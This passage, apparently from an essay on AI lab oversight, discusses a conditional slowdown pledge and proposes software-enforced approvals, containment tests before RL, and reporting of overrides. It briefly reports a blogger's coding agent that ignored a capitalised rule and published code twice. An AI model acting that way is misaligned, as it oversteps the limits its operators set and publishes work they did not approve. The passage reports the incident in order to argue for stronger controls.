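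Outsiders have less information to judge by. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Like the autumn delay, the pledge set no condition that outsiders could see the company break. The blog makes a similar point about coding agents. One of the blogger's own agents ignored a rule in capital letters and published code twice, and he concluded that written rules do not bind an agent unless software enforces them. OpenAI's Control Room already enforces approvals with software. A developer could have such a system also require the record of a passed containment test before RL, and report any override to the board or a regulator the same day.
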